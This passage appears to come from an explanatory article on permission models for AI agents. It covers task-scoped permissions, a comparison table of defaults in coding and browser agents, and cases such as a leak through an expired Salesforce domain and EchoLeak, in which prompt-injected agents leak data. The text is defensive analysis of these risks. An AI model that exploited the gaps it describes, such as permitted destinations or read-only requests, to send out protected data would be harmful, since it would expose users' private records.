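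Nobody can restore a removed permission during the task, even by approving a prompt. Work that needs the permission must start as a new task, and any protected data passed to it keeps its restrictions unless an authorised step lowers them. This reduces the risk of careless approvals, though somebody still has to approve the original task limits.

Silverlock accepts that the model can't prevent leaks through a compromised destination that the policy still permits, as happened with Salesforce's expired domain. Removing all external destinations before the agent read customer records would have stopped that leak, but a restricted policy that kept the old domain could still have let the data out.

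The model also assumes that each task acts under one person's authority. In a shared workspace, an agent might answer Bob's question using a document that Alice is allowed to read but Bob isn't. Silverlock doesn't claim to solve this problem. Running separate tasks for each person would be safer but would make the shared agent less useful.

### Defaults in coding and browser agents

Commercial coding agents mostly restrict the environment or review individual actions. Claude Code now uses a model to review actions by default, although the agent can edit project files without review. Developers can add rules for particular commands. Because a model decides which calls to block, the review doesn't provide the fixed boundary of a default-deny policy.

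OpenAI launched the cloud version of its Codex coding agent in May 2025 without internet access during tasks, and soon let users enable it for chosen domains. The initial setting blocks leaks over the network even if an injection controls the model. Once a user allows a domain, the questions raised by the Salesforce case apply to it. EchoLeak showed that limiting an agent to read-only requests doesn't prevent leaks.

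| System | Enforced by default | What people must configure | Treatment of unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES in Agent Framework | Nothing until the developer enables it | Data labels and limits for each tool | Trusted and public |
| Agent Access Model | Refusal of undeclared actions, if developers build it as described | Task limits and the events that reduce them | The task starts restricted or doesn't start |
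| Claude Code, 2026 | A model's review of actions, with exceptions such as edits to project files | Rules for particular commands | The default review doesn't require provenance labels |
| Codex cloud, at launch | No internet access during tasks | Permitted domains, in a later update | The network block applies whatever the data's origin |

A browser agent needs network access, so its developers have to restrict which sites it can visit or what it can do there. When Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it blocked some high-risk categories of site, including financial services, and had the agent ask the user before making purchases. OpenAI launched Atlas that October with an optional logged-out mode, in which the agent can't access the user's accounts, so a prompt injection can't make it read a mailbox that requires a login. The same protection while logged in would require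 a policy that separates the mailbox from the other sites the agent visits.
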